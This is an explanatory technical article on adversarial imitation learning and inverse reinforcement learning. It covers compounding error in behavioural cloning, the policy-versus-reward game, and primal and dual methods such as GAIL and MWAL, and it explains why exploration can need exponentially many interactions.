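# Primal and dual adversarial imitation learning and the exploration problem they share

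## Imitation as a game between a policy and a reward function

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns how to act from recordings of an expert, such as a person driving a car, instead of from a reward written by an engineer. Adversarial imitation learning is a family of methods that train two programs against each other. The first controls behaviour. The second repeatedly searches for a reward function, a rule that awards points for what happens, under which the expert scores higher than the first program. When it can no longer find one, the first program does about as well as the expert. Much of the literature calls this approach inverse reinforcement learning, after reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect a known reward by trial and error. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) cites its use in autonomous driving and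 Google Maps.

The approach can work with few demonstrations, but it can also need a great deal of interaction with the environment. Explaining why requires separating the game from the work each player does to make a move.

### A robot in a maze

A robot finding its way through a maze can be modeled as a Markov decision process. An episode lasts H steps, for example 100, and H is called the horizon. At each step, the robot is in a state (its square) and takes an action (a move). The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

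A reward function f assigns each state-action pair a number between −1 and 1, and J(π, f) is the expected total reward of policy π under f over one episode. The robot never sees the true reward r. In this maze, r gives one point for every step in the permitted corridors and nothing in a closed wing behind a one-way door at the first junction. The robot has a set of demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert policy π_E that keeps to the permitted route and collects 100 points.

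The learner picks its policy from a class Π, and its opponent picks reward functions from a class F. Ren and colleagues assume, as is usual, that Π contains the expert, that F contains the true reward, and that F contains −f whenever it contains f. The guarantees weaken when these idealised assumptions fail.

### Why copied behaviour drifts

The simplest way to use the recordings is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. The robot doesn't need to practise in the maze. But the recordings contain only squares the expert visited, so one wrong move can put the robot on a square that isn't in them, where its next move is little better than a guess.

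Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the horizon. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that if each step's cost is between 0 and 1, a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can incur up to H²ε more cost than the expert over an episode of H steps. The extra cost can be about this large in some problems, including the maze. Suppose the cloned robot copies the expert perfectly except at the first junction, where it takes the one-way door in one episode out of ten. Its error rate averaged over the 100 steps of the expert's route is only 0.001, but each wrong turn forfeits the remaining 99 points, so the robot loses about 10 points per episode, and H²ε is 10. *Action Chunking and Exploratory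 Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes on-expert error, which measures mistakes on the expert's states, from trajectory error, which measures what happens when the learned policy runs by itself.

It is less clear how often practical problems behave like this. With discrete choices, such as moves in a maze or words in a sentence, compounding can be mild. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) cite work from 2024 in which a longer horizon may do no harm if the learner trains with a suitable loss. Swamy's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Interactive Learning* (2026), responds that this result applies to learners whose policy class contains the expert. Swamy argues that compounding is in general unavoidable in misspecified problems, where no policy in Π can reproduce the expert.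 An experiment in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) is consistent with this claim. On simulated locomotion tasks with partial observations, the loss per step of cloned policies depended strongly on the horizon, which ranged from 50 to 450 steps, whereas earlier tests with a well-specified learner had found little dependence. This evidence is only suggestive because the two results come from separate sets of experiments.

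With continuous actions, such as motor torques, the theoretical results are worse. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that trajectory error can exceed on-expert error by a factor exponential in H, even in stable systems, where the effects of a small disturbance die away. In their proof, the learner faces one of two possible systems and has too little data to tell which, and any policy that copies the expert closely will destabilise one of them. The result concerns smooth, simple policies, and in their simulations policies that commit to several actions at a time did much better. Because the result applies to every method that learns from recordings alone, including adversarial methods, the game by itself does not prevent drift, but letting the learner act in the environment helps.

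DAgger, the algorithm of Ross and colleagues, needs the expert to be available during training. The robot runs its current policy, the expert labels every square it reached with the right move, and the robot retrains on everything collected so far. If the trained policy errs at rate ε on the states it visits itself, its performance falls short of the expert's by at most uHε, where u is the largest shortfall one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately. For ordinary dead ends u is small, because the expert soon walks back out. At a one-way door u is close to H, so the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

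### The game and what it guarantees

Adversarial imitation learning does without the expert on call. It needs the original recordings and the freedom to run the learner in the maze or in a simulator, where each step the learner takes counts as one interaction. It then compares whole runs. But by what measure? In a plain-language account, Swamy (2021), in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, gives the example of an expert who swerves left around a tree half the time and right the other half: a learner that minimises one common measure of difference may steer down the middle. Since nobody knows beforehand which differences matter, the method guards against the worst of them:

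min over π in Π, max over f in F: J(π_E, f) − J(π, f)

The policy player chooses π and the reward player (also called the discriminator) chooses f. Syed and Schapire cast imitation in essentially this form in their 2007 paper, *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. We call the inner maximum, L(π), the game loss of π. It is the largest amount by which the expert outperforms π under any reward function in F.

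J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) ≤ L(π), because r is one of the functions in F.

The smallest possible L(π) is 0, because π = π_E achieves it and F contains the negative of each of its members.

So a learner that reduces L(π) to 2 points is at most 2 points worse than the expert under the true reward, even though it never learns what that reward is. For the cloned robot above, the f that puts it furthest behind the expert assigns +1 on the expert's route and −1 everywhere else. Under this f, the robot scores about 20 points less per episode than the expert, which is more than the 10 points it loses under r.

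Running the learner also helps here, because cloning counts taking the one-way door as a single wrong action, while the game counts the hundred steps in the wrong place that follow. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows that with a game loss of ε per step, the gap to the expert is at most on the order of εH when the game compares rewards along the learner's own runs, and εH² when it only compares actions on the expert's states. But the same ε can be harder to reach in the first case. To get its game loss down to one point, the robot can take the one-way door in at most one episode out of 200, which means an error rate of one in 20,000 steps on the expert's states. Swamy's thesis makes the general point that where mistakes are irreversible, a fixed game loss can require an error rate that shrinks as the horizon grows.

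If the true reward r lies outside F, the guarantee weakens gradually. If some f in F is within δ of r at every state and action, swapping r for f changes each policy's total reward by at most Hδ, so the gap is at most L(π) + 2Hδ. Syed and Schapire's theorem includes a matching term, along with terms for short recordings and for inexact moves by the policy player. They also show that if F does not contain negatives, the best policy can beat the expert under every reward in F. For example, an engineer who knows that certain features of a state are never bad can allow the reward player only to reward them.

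### Regret, and how the players reach an equilibrium

Neither player can solve this game in one move, so they play it in rounds, T of them. Two kinds of update rule matter. A best response is the choice that is optimal against the other player's current choice. A no-regret rule takes the long view. In round t a player makes a choice x_t and suffers a loss ℓ_t(x_t), and its regret after T rounds compares it with the best single choice in hindsight:

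Reg(T) = Σ ℓ_t(x_t) − min over x of Σ ℓ_t(x)

The rule is no-regret if Reg(T)/T goes to zero whatever losses arrive, even when an adversary picks them. Swamy's thesis illustrates the idea with three options and two kinds of round:

| | Loss in an A round | Loss in a B round |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Option 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose A and B alternate for 100 rounds, and a player starts with option 1 and then always chooses the option that would have been best in the previous round. It switches to option 2 after each A round and back to option 1 after each B round, so it loses 1 every round, for a total of 100. A player that held option 3 throughout would have lost 1 in total. A player that instead chooses the option with the lowest total loss so far loses 1 in each of the first two rounds and then stays with option 3, for a total loss of 2.98. Choosing by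 past totals works here but fails against some other sequences, and rules with a general guarantee add a penalty that keeps the choices from changing abruptly. Gradient descent with small steps also has such a guarantee when the losses are convex.

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire turned this into a way of solving games in the 1990s. *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* gives both a simple no-regret rule and a method, built on it, for approximately solving a game. Let U(x, y) be the payoff, with one player choosing x to make it small by a no-regret rule, and the other answering each x_t with the best response y_t. Write V for the value of the game, and x̄ and ȳ for strategies that draw one of the T rounds at random and play that round's choice. The lecture notes *Zero-sum Game + Boosting* derive what amounts to this chain:

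max over y of U(x̄, y) ≤ (1/T) Σ U(x_t, y_t) ≤ min over x of U(x, ȳ) + Reg(T)/T ≤ V + Reg(T)/T

The left-hand step holds because a single y cannot do better against the whole mixture than a y_t chosen for each x_t does on average. The middle step is the definition of regret, with U(x, y_t) as the loss in round t. The right-hand step holds because the x player can keep its loss at or below the value of the game against any fixed ȳ. Together, the steps show that neither player can gain more than Reg(T)/T by departing from x̄ or ȳ, so the pair is an approximate equilibrium. For many no-regret rules, Reg(T) grows like the square root of T, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

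The chain gives a guarantee for the average over rounds, and for the no-regret player it also gives one for a single round. Some x_t must do at least as well against its worst opponent as the average in the middle of the chain, because an average cannot lie below all its members. The best response in each round already measures how well x_t does against that opponent, so one can keep the x_t with the lowest score. The best-responding player has a guarantee only for the average. Suppose an expert takes the north corridor in half the demonstrations and the south corridor in the rest, and the policy player's best responses alternate between always north and always south. Either policy alone has a large game loss, since a reward for the corridor it never takes distinguishes it from the expert. The mixture, which chooses one of the two policies by coin toss at the start of each episode and follows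 it throughout, matches the expert exactly. Syed and Schapire return such a mixture and note that at least one policy in it must meet their guarantee by itself, but which one depends on the true reward, which is unknown. Programs still tend to return a single policy. For example, the pseudocode for standard methods in Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, picks the one with the lowest validation error.

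Either player can be the no-regret one, and methods go by the name of primal or dual according to which it is.

### What a round costs

The analysis so far is in terms of rounds of the game. Swamy's thesis proves that the number of rounds needed is polynomial in the horizon and the inverse of the error, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and actions. The theorem assumes an oracle for each player, a procedure that returns that player's update on request, however much work the update takes.

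Ren and colleagues show that the mixture's gap to the expert is at most the sum of the two players' average regrets, and theoretical work from 2026 still divides the problem this way. Keeping regret low is often easy for the reward player. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the reward is linear in its parameters, plain gradient steps are enough. The policy player's task is much harder because it amounts to reinforcement learning on rewards that an adversary picks.

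With a map of the maze, the robot can compute a good policy for each new reward function. Syed and Schapire's main algorithm assumes such a map, meaning that it knows how actions lead to states, and finds the policy by standard planning. Without a map, the robot has to learn the maze by moving through it. If the current reward function gives a reward only at one dead end, the robot scores zero on every run until it reaches that dead end, and it can't calculate beforehand where to go. This is the problem of exploration, which Swamy's thesis defines as "experiencing the right outcomes". Exploration is global when the robot searches the whole reachable maze, including corridors the expert never entered. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) places this problem in the policy player's half of the error, which the proof controls by giving the learner a bonus for trying what it knows little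 about. The part of Swamy's thesis that contains the theorem mostly leaves out the interactions needed for exploration, so a modest number of rounds can still require an enormous number of interactions.

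## What primal and dual mean, and where GAIL falls

How much work a round takes depends largely on which player best-responds. Swamy and colleagues named the two arrangements primal and dual in *Of Moments and Matching*. In a primal method, the policy player follows a no-regret rule and the reward player best-responds. A dual method reverses these roles.

A dual method runs as follows, in a form close to the one Ren and colleagues give. Here η is a small step size:

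```
choose any reward f_1 in F
for t = 1, ..., T:
    π_t     <- policy that maximises J(π, f_t), found by a full run of RL
    f_{t+1} <- f_t + η × gradient in f of [J(π_E, f) − J(π_t, f)]
return the mixture of π_1, ..., π_T
```

A primal method reverses the roles:

```
choose any policy π_1 in Π
for t = 1, ..., T:
    f_t     <- reward in F that maximises J(π_E, f) − J(π_t, f)
    π_{t+1} <- no-regret update of the policy, given f_1, ..., f_t
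return the π_t with the smallest game loss
```

In each round, a primal method changes the policy slightly, while a dual method changes the reward slightly. The two are easy to confuse because the policy in a dual method also learns by small gradient steps. However, it takes thousands of them per round and can end the round far from where it began. When Ren and colleagues write that primal approaches "don't optimize the reward to completion in their inner loop", they mean that the policy takes one small step towards collecting more of the current reward instead of maximising it, though the phrase can be misread as describing the reward player.

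A practical way to tell a best-responding player from a no-regret player is to imagine erasing its memory at the start of every round. A best-responding player would only need time to retrain, since it uses nothing from earlier rounds, but a no-regret player's rule would stop working because it depends on them.

### One round of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The standard example of a dual method is *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). Each state's reward is a weighted sum of its features, with weights θ. The learner takes each path with probability proportional to e raised to the path's total reward, so paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

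Take a small maze whose first junction offers route C or a passage to a second junction, which offers routes A and B. All three routes lead to the exit. Each has a single feature, which counts 1 when the robot takes that route. In ten demonstrations the expert takes A six times, B three times and C once. The weights start at zero, and a round then goes like this:

1. *Backward pass.* Starting from the exit, the algorithm adds up e^(reward) over all the paths that remain from each junction. With zero rewards every path contributes 1, so the second junction gets 2 and the first gets 3.
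2. *Policy.* Each action's probability is its share of the total. At the first junction the robot takes C with probability 1/3 and goes on with probability 2/3, and at the second it picks A or B with equal probability.
3. *Forward pass.* Following these probabilities from the start gives the expected feature counts of the learner, which are 1/3 for each route.
4. *Reward step.* The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the learner's: 0.267 for A, −0.033 for B and −0.233 for C. With a step size of 1, these become the new weights.

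In the next round, by the same calculation, the robot goes down A in 42.6% of episodes, B in 31.6% and C in 25.8%. The weights stop changing when the split matches the expert's 60%, 30% and 10%. At that point, A's weight is about 1.8 higher than C's, and B's is about 1.1 higher than C's.

Steps 1 to 3 are the policy player's best response. They compute the best policy for the current weights from scratch, where "best" includes a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the choice of path. Without that bonus, the robot would take A every time in the second round and B every time in the third, like the earlier robot that alternated between the north and south corridors. Swamy and colleagues include an entropy bonus in their definition of a dual method for this reason. They note that the policy tends to shift rapidly as f changes without the bonus, and that adding it lets the method return a single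 policy.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. On held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 75.3% for an earlier inverse reinforcement learning method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. Because the road map was known, each best response could be computed without interaction.

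The 2008 algorithm is exact only when each action has a certain outcome. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains the later version that handles chance. This version rewards only the randomness in the robot's own choices, because rewarding the randomness of whole paths would also favour actions with unpredictable and possibly risky outcomes.

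### The other meaning of "dual"

In optimisation, "primal" and "dual" describe two versions of one problem, and papers on imitation use the words in this sense as well. Gleave and Toyer start from a constrained problem, which they call the primal: find the policy with the most causal entropy, H(π), among those whose expected feature counts μ(π) equal the expert's, μ_E. The usual way to handle such a constraint is to turn it into a penalty, with one multiplier θ for each feature:

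Λ(π, θ) = H(π) + θ · (μ(π) − μ_E)

The dual problem is to choose the θ that minimises the maximum of Λ over policies. Since θ · μ(π) is the total reward of π when θ gives the reward weights, the multipliers are the reward function. Gleave and Toyer solve the dual problem by dual ascent, which alternates between maximising Λ exactly over policies and taking one gradient step on θ. The taxi algorithm uses the same loop, so the two senses of "dual" agree here.

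Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe older methods such as Ziebart's as dual ascent, but they call the reinforcement learning inside each round "the primal problem". A method described as repeatedly solving the primal problem can therefore be a dual method.

"Primal-dual" has a different meaning in Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), where it refers to the mathematics of linear programming and not to which player best-responds. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* treats imitation as a problem with three sets of variables: how often the learner visits each state and action, the expected total future cost from each state, and the weights of the cost function. The algorithm changes all three sets in small steps, although neither player in the imitation game chooses the expected future costs.

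### GAIL's training loop

Ho and Ermon write that dual ascent works well if the problem inside each round is easy, but that in inverse reinforcement learning this problem amounts to reinforcement learning. Their alternative, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), takes a single policy step each round instead of solving that problem fully.

GAIL's reward player is a neural network, D, that looks at a state and action and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The number estimates the probability that the pair came from the learner, so a high value means "learner" and a low value means "expert". Each round has four steps:

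1. *Sampling.* The current policy runs in the environment and produces a batch of trajectories. These are the round's interactions.
2. *Discriminator step.* The network takes one gradient step that increases the average of log D over the learner's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the expert's. This is the ordinary objective for training a classifier to tell two sets of data apart.
3. *Reward.* The policy's reward for each pair becomes f = −log D. Ho and Ermon write this as a cost, log D, to be minimised.
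4. *Policy step.* The policy takes one step of trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO). The algorithm estimates how much reward followed each sampled action and makes the better actions more likely, subject to a cap on how far the action probabilities may move on average over the visited states. The cap stops noise in the estimate from throwing the policy off course.

If training brought D to its optimum, its output for each state-action pair would be the learner's share of all visits to that pair. Where the learner and the expert visit equally often, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. Where the expert visits nine times as often as the learner, D is 0.1 and the reward is 2.30. Where the learner visits nine times as often as the expert, D is 0.9 and the reward is only 0.11, and where only the learner visits, the reward is zero. The reward is therefore highest at pairs that the expert visits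 and the learner does not yet visit. Once the two match, the reward is 0.69 everywhere and no longer favours any pair over another.

This is a variant of the game between π and f described earlier. Rewards there lay between −1 and 1, but −log D can be any positive number. A penalty ψ(f) takes the place of the missing limit, so that the reward player maximises

J(π_E, f) − J(π, f) − ψ(f)

where ψ(f) is the total of f − log(1 − e^(−f)) that the expert collects. That expression is smallest at f = 0.69 and grows on either side, so the reward player gains nothing by inflating the expert's rewards without end. Putting f = −log D into this objective gives the classifier objective of step 2. Its maximum over all possible D is, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's visits and the expert's, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

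### Why GAIL is only roughly primal

Swamy and colleagues list GAIL as primal, and the policy half of the definition fits reasonably well, since a trust-region step is small by design. But the discriminator takes one gradient step from its previous values each round, rather than best-responding. Resetting it to random values at the start of every round would give the robot an almost random reward, so GAIL's reward player also depends on its past.

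Calling GAIL primal is fair to the extent that its discriminator keeps up with the policy. Swamy and colleagues build this condition into their own method, AdVIL, which like GAIL alternates single gradient steps. They call AdVIL primal because they give the reward player a higher learning rate than the policy. GAIL's pseudocode doesn't specify a ratio between the two learning rates.

Ho, Gupta and Ermon published a cleaner primal method in the same year as GAIL. The policy takes the same kind of trust-region step, but the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, so the best response takes only simple arithmetic. If the weight vector can have length at most 1, the best weights point in the direction of the expert's feature counts minus the learner's. In the three-route maze, when the learner takes each route a third of the time, that difference is (0.267, −0.033, −0.233), and scaling it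 to length 1 gives (0.75, −0.09, −0.66). The maximum-entropy method calculates the same difference but adds a small multiple of it to the old weights, while this method computes the new weights from the difference alone.

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with two versions of this method on nine simulated control tasks, with equal amounts of interaction. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, while both linear versions did worse than random actions on a four-legged walker called Ant. GAIL's advantage may come from its neural network, which can express many more rewards than a weighted sum of fixed features, rather than from only partly training the reward player. Although each round took less work, GAIL still needed about as many interactions as TRPO had needed to train the expert from the true reward.

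In principle, it need not matter that neither of GAIL's players best-responds. The bound of Ren and colleagues adds up the two players' average regrets, and a player that best-responds in every round never has positive regret. Primal and dual methods are the special cases in which one of the two terms drops out, but a game between two no-regret players also has a guarantee. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) describes a method of this kind, called online apprenticeship learning. The average regret of its policy player shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds.

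GAIL lacks a general proof that its neural networks keep regret low. Kamoutsi and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers had studied convergence to the best solution only for linear environments with linear or nearly linear costs, and that it was unclear whether such methods converge at all in other cases.

### Two policy updates called primal

The primal pseudocode above leaves the policy's no-regret update open, and the choice makes a large difference to the cost of a round. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy and colleagues write it as a complete optimisation:

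π_{t+1} = the policy that maximises J(π, average of f_1, ..., f_t) + H(π)

This rule, follow the regularised leader, is a more careful version of choosing by past totals. It counts as gradual because the average reward function changes slowly. Since every reward lies between −1 and 1, adding the hundredth reward function to the average of the first 99 changes the reward of any state and action by at most 0.02. Over an episode of 100 steps, that changes a policy's total reward by at most 2.

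The target changes little between rounds, but finding the best policy for it is still what the paper calls "a full RL problem at each iteration". A round of this primal method therefore takes about as much work as a round of a dual one, at least when the learner starts from scratch each time. GAIL's policy step, by contrast, needs only one batch of trajectories.

Both updates can fairly be called primal, since the paper notes that any no-regret rule works. But the label then specifies only which player has to take past rounds into account, not how much interaction a round takes. The claim that "primal methods solve a full reinforcement learning problem every round" is true of the averaging version but false of a single gradient step.

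### Syed and Schapire's algorithm is dual

The same 2023 paper lists Syed and Schapire's algorithm, MWAL, as primal and credits them with its primal pseudocode, but their 2007 paper describes the reverse.

MWAL keeps one positive weight for each of k reward features. In every round it rescales the weights to sum to 1, uses them as a reward function, and computes a near-optimal policy for that reward. It then measures the policy's feature counts and multiplies each weight by β^g, where β is a constant slightly below 1 and g is a number between 0 and 1 that increases with the policy's count minus the expert's for that feature. Features on which the policy lags behind the expert therefore gain weight relative to the rest.

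With three features and 100 rounds, β is 0.87, so even the largest possible surplus reduces a weight by only 13% before rescaling. The algorithm is a dual method by the definition in *Of Moments and Matching*, because it changes the reward in small steps and fully optimizes the policy against each new reward.

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* also describes MWAL as a policy player that best-responds to a cost player that uses multiplicative weights. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) likewise describes a no-regret "reward player" and a "policy player" that best-responds.

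The primal label is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 classification by Swamy and colleagues, which puts an earlier algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng among the dual methods. Syed and Schapire say that the step requiring the most computation in each round is the same in their algorithm as in Abbeel and Ng's, namely finding an optimal policy for a given reward and computing its feature counts. They claim that their algorithm needs fewer rounds, with the number growing with ln k instead of k ln k. The wrong label doesn't affect the 2023 paper's theorem on the complexity of inverse reinforcement learning, because the theorem covers both primal and dual methods.

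### The main algorithms side by side

The primal and dual labels fit some methods only loosely. One is AdRIL, which Swamy and colleagues introduced alongside AdVIL. It computes the reward directly from stored data. In round k, the expert's actions earn +1 and the learner's actions from past rounds earn −1/k. Swamy explains that because the stored data only grows, the reward changes slowly and acts as the no-regret player, while the policy best-responds by reinforcement learning.

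SQIL (2019) uses a similar reward but never updates it. Swamy and colleagues still list it as dual, but they call it a degenerate case of AdRIL and note that a fixed reward removes the guarantee on the quality of the result.

| Method | Policy player, each round | Reward player, each round | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Full solution for the current reward, with entropy | One gradient step | Dual |
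| MWAL | Near-optimal policy for the current reward | One multiplicative-weights step | Dual, though listed as primal in 2023 |
| AdRIL | Reinforcement learning on the current reward, with entropy | Slow change as stored data accumulate | Dual |
| SQIL | Reinforcement learning on a fixed reward | No move | Listed as dual, without the guarantee |
| Averaging version of 2023 | Full solution for the average of past rewards | Best response | Primal |
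| Ho, Gupta and Ermon's linear method | One trust-region step | Exact best response | Primal |
| AdVIL | One gradient step at a low learning rate | One gradient step at a higher rate | Approximately primal |
| GAIL | One trust-region step | One gradient step | Approximately primal |
| Online apprenticeship learning | One no-regret step | One no-regret step | Neither |

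## Why both must search widely even when the reward stands still

Primal and dual methods differ in which player moves slowly, but in both the learner has to discover through interaction how to reach the places that pay. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy and colleagues prove that the cost of this can grow exponentially with the horizon. Their Theorem 3.1 covers the dual template and the averaging version of the primal one. It shows that there is an environment, with an expert and classes Π and F, in which returning a policy π that satisfies

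J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) < ½ V_max

requires Ω(|A|^H) interactions. Here |A| is the number of actions, V_max is the value of the optimal policy, and Ω means "at least some constant times". In other words, merely coming within half the maximum value of the expert can take exponentially many steps.

### One rewarded leaf among a million

The environment in the proof is a tree. A robot starts at the root and turns left or right at each of H junctions. The paths never rejoin, so every sequence of turns ends at a different leaf. With H = 20, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves.

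The expert always turns left. The true reward r is 1 at the leftmost leaf and 0 everywhere else, and F consists of the 1,048,576 functions that are each 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else. Since V_max is 1, a policy passes the theorem's test only if it reaches the leftmost leaf in more than half of its episodes.

Before the tree was used in imitation learning, Kakade (2003) used it in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* for a lower bound on ordinary reinforcement learning, and credited the result to 1999 work by Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng. In that version, a random leaf holds the reward, and the learner may use a simulator that can start from any state. Because the learner doesn't have to walk from the root each time, mapping the tree takes about two steps per leaf instead of 20, but the number of leaves is still exponential in the horizon.

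Kakade's learner doesn't know where the reward is, but the learner in the imitation game has the current reward function f and can evaluate it at any state. If it also knew that 20 left turns lead to the leftmost leaf, it could work out the path without taking a step. The bound therefore carries over to imitation only if the learner doesn't know the effects of its actions.

To make this precise, suppose that each junction has two unmarked buttons, that a coin toss decides which one opens the left corridor, and that nothing at a junction reveals what lies beyond it. The robot then knows which leaf gives the reward, but all 1,048,576 button sequences are equally likely to lead there, and each failed episode rules out only one of them. The robot needs 524,288 episodes, or about 10.5 million interactions, for an even chance of finding the leaf, and twice that in the worst case.

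In the dual template, the policy player has to best-respond to a reward given at only one leaf, so it has to find that leaf. Swamy and colleagues describe this as a new reinforcement learning problem in each round.

In the primal template, the policy player maximises the average of all past rewards, so several leaves may have a reward. If the reward player has chosen leaf A once and leaf B twice, the average reward is 1/3 at A and 2/3 at B. A robot that has found A can't stop there, because another leaf may have a higher reward. Swamy and colleagues conclude that it still has to visit every leaf.

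Under either template, the method can't return a policy that reaches the expert's leaf most of the time unless the robot has found that leaf or made a very lucky guess. This is true whatever rewards the method uses along the way.

### Small steps towards a fixed reward

Both methods need a full search. This is unsurprising for the averaging method but less obvious for GAIL, which changes its policy in small steps.

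Ren and colleagues explain why in a footnote. If the reward player could choose only the true reward r, the game would be ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward. The best single policy in hindsight would then be the optimal policy. A no-regret policy player would therefore have to find it eventually, however small its steps, and in the worst case this takes extensive exploration.

On the tree, smaller steps reduce the number of episodes needed per round but increase the number of rounds. A robot that presses buttons at random reaches the leaf with the reward once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. At 50 episodes per round, it takes about 21,000 rounds on average to get its first reward.

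The policy gradient shows how little the robot has to go on until then. Give the policy one adjustable number θ for each button at each junction, and let it press a button with probability proportional to e^θ. If p_h is the probability of the correct button at the h-th junction on the expert's route, the expected reward is

J = p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_H

and its derivative with respect to the θ of the correct button at junction h is

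∂J/∂θ_h = J × (1 − p_h)

When the policy is uniform, every p_h is ½, so J is 2^−H and each of these derivatives is 2^−(H+1), which halves with each step added to the horizon. For 20 steps it is about 0.0000005. The derivative for the wrong button has the same size and the opposite sign. At junctions off the expert's route, all derivatives are zero.

Even a robot that could compute this gradient exactly would learn slowly. With a step size of 1, it would need about 118,000 updates before it followed the expert's route more than half the time.

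A robot that estimates the gradient from its own episodes is worse off, because a batch without reward gives an estimate of exactly zero. A batch of 1,000 random episodes has only about a 0.1% chance of containing a reward. Kakade makes the same point with a chain of states in which most actions lead away from the goal. An estimate of zero is very close to the gradient's true size, but it gives no direction, which the learner needs to improve.

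Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove a more general result about vanishing gradients. They use a corridor of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end and four actions, one of which leads towards it. If the corridor is long and the policy chooses that action with probability below ¼ in every state, the gradient and many of the higher derivatives are at most (1/3)^(H/4). For H = 1,000, the gradient is below 10^−119, although the policy falls at least 125 points short of the optimum on a scale that ends at 1,001. A method that stops when the gradient is small would therefore return a very poor policy.

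Small gradients are only part of the problem. Agarwal and colleagues point out that their corridor is hard only for methods that follow the gradient. It has just H + 2 states, and algorithms that explore systematically solve it in a polynomial number of steps. The tree is hard even for these algorithms if they ignore the demonstrations, because it has a million places to look.

The same paper shows that the natural policy gradient, which also takes small steps, avoids the vanishing gradient. The ordinary gradient scales each state's contribution by how often the policy visits that state, and the natural policy gradient cancels this factor. With exact gradients, it gets within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, where γ is a discount factor that plays the role of the horizon. For an effective horizon of 20 and an error of 0.5, that is 1,600 updates, regardless of the number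 of states.

This matters for GAIL because its policy step, TRPO, closely resembles the natural gradient when steps are small. But the guarantee assumes that the learner has each action's advantage over the policy's average in every state. At the last junction on the expert's route, the correct button has an advantage of half a point, a strong signal. A robot that learns from its own episodes can measure this advantage only by reaching that junction and pressing the button, which a uniform policy does on average once in 1,048,576 episodes.

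### What the bound takes for granted

The exponential amount of exploration depends on paths that never merge. On an open grid with four moves, a 20-step episode allows about a trillion sequences of moves, but the robot can reach only 841 squares. If it records where each move leads, it has at most 3,364 combinations of square and move to try.

Published guarantees for adversarial imitation are consistent with this. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) tabulates them on a scale where an episode's total reward is at most 1. For a finite set S of states, the table includes a 2023 method whose interaction grows as H|S|²|A|/ε², up to logarithmic factors. This rate is polynomial in the number of states, but the tree has about 2.1 million states at 20 steps and twice as many with each further step, so the rate doesn't contradict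 the theorem.

The bound also relies on the standard assumption that the learner knows f but not where its actions lead. In *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025), for example, the learner observes each reward function in full but has to learn the effects of its actions by interacting.

By itself, though, this kind of ignorance can take little interaction to resolve. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) uses a family of environments that all share one reward. For each starting state, a hidden bit determines which of two actions leads to the good outcome. A learner with no data from a starting state has to guess and is wrong half the time, but taking either action once reveals the bit. On the tree, by contrast, the robot has to get 20 such bits right in the same episode before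 anything confirms that its choices were correct.

That difficulty disappears if the reward gives partial credit. Suppose F also contains the function that pays one point for every correct turn along the expert's route. The reward player would choose it over r, because it separates the expert from a uniformly random learner by about 19 points instead of one. At the first junction, the derivative for the correct button would be about ½, roughly a million times larger than before. A robot that remembers its mistakes would need at most 21 episodes, since each wrong turn reveals the correct button at one junction.

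GAIL's reward gives partial credit of this kind when the discriminator is accurate, so the learner gets a signal at the first junction. A version of GAIL that could treat every junction separately would probably solve this tree without an exhaustive search. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, which establishes only that some F makes the problem hard.

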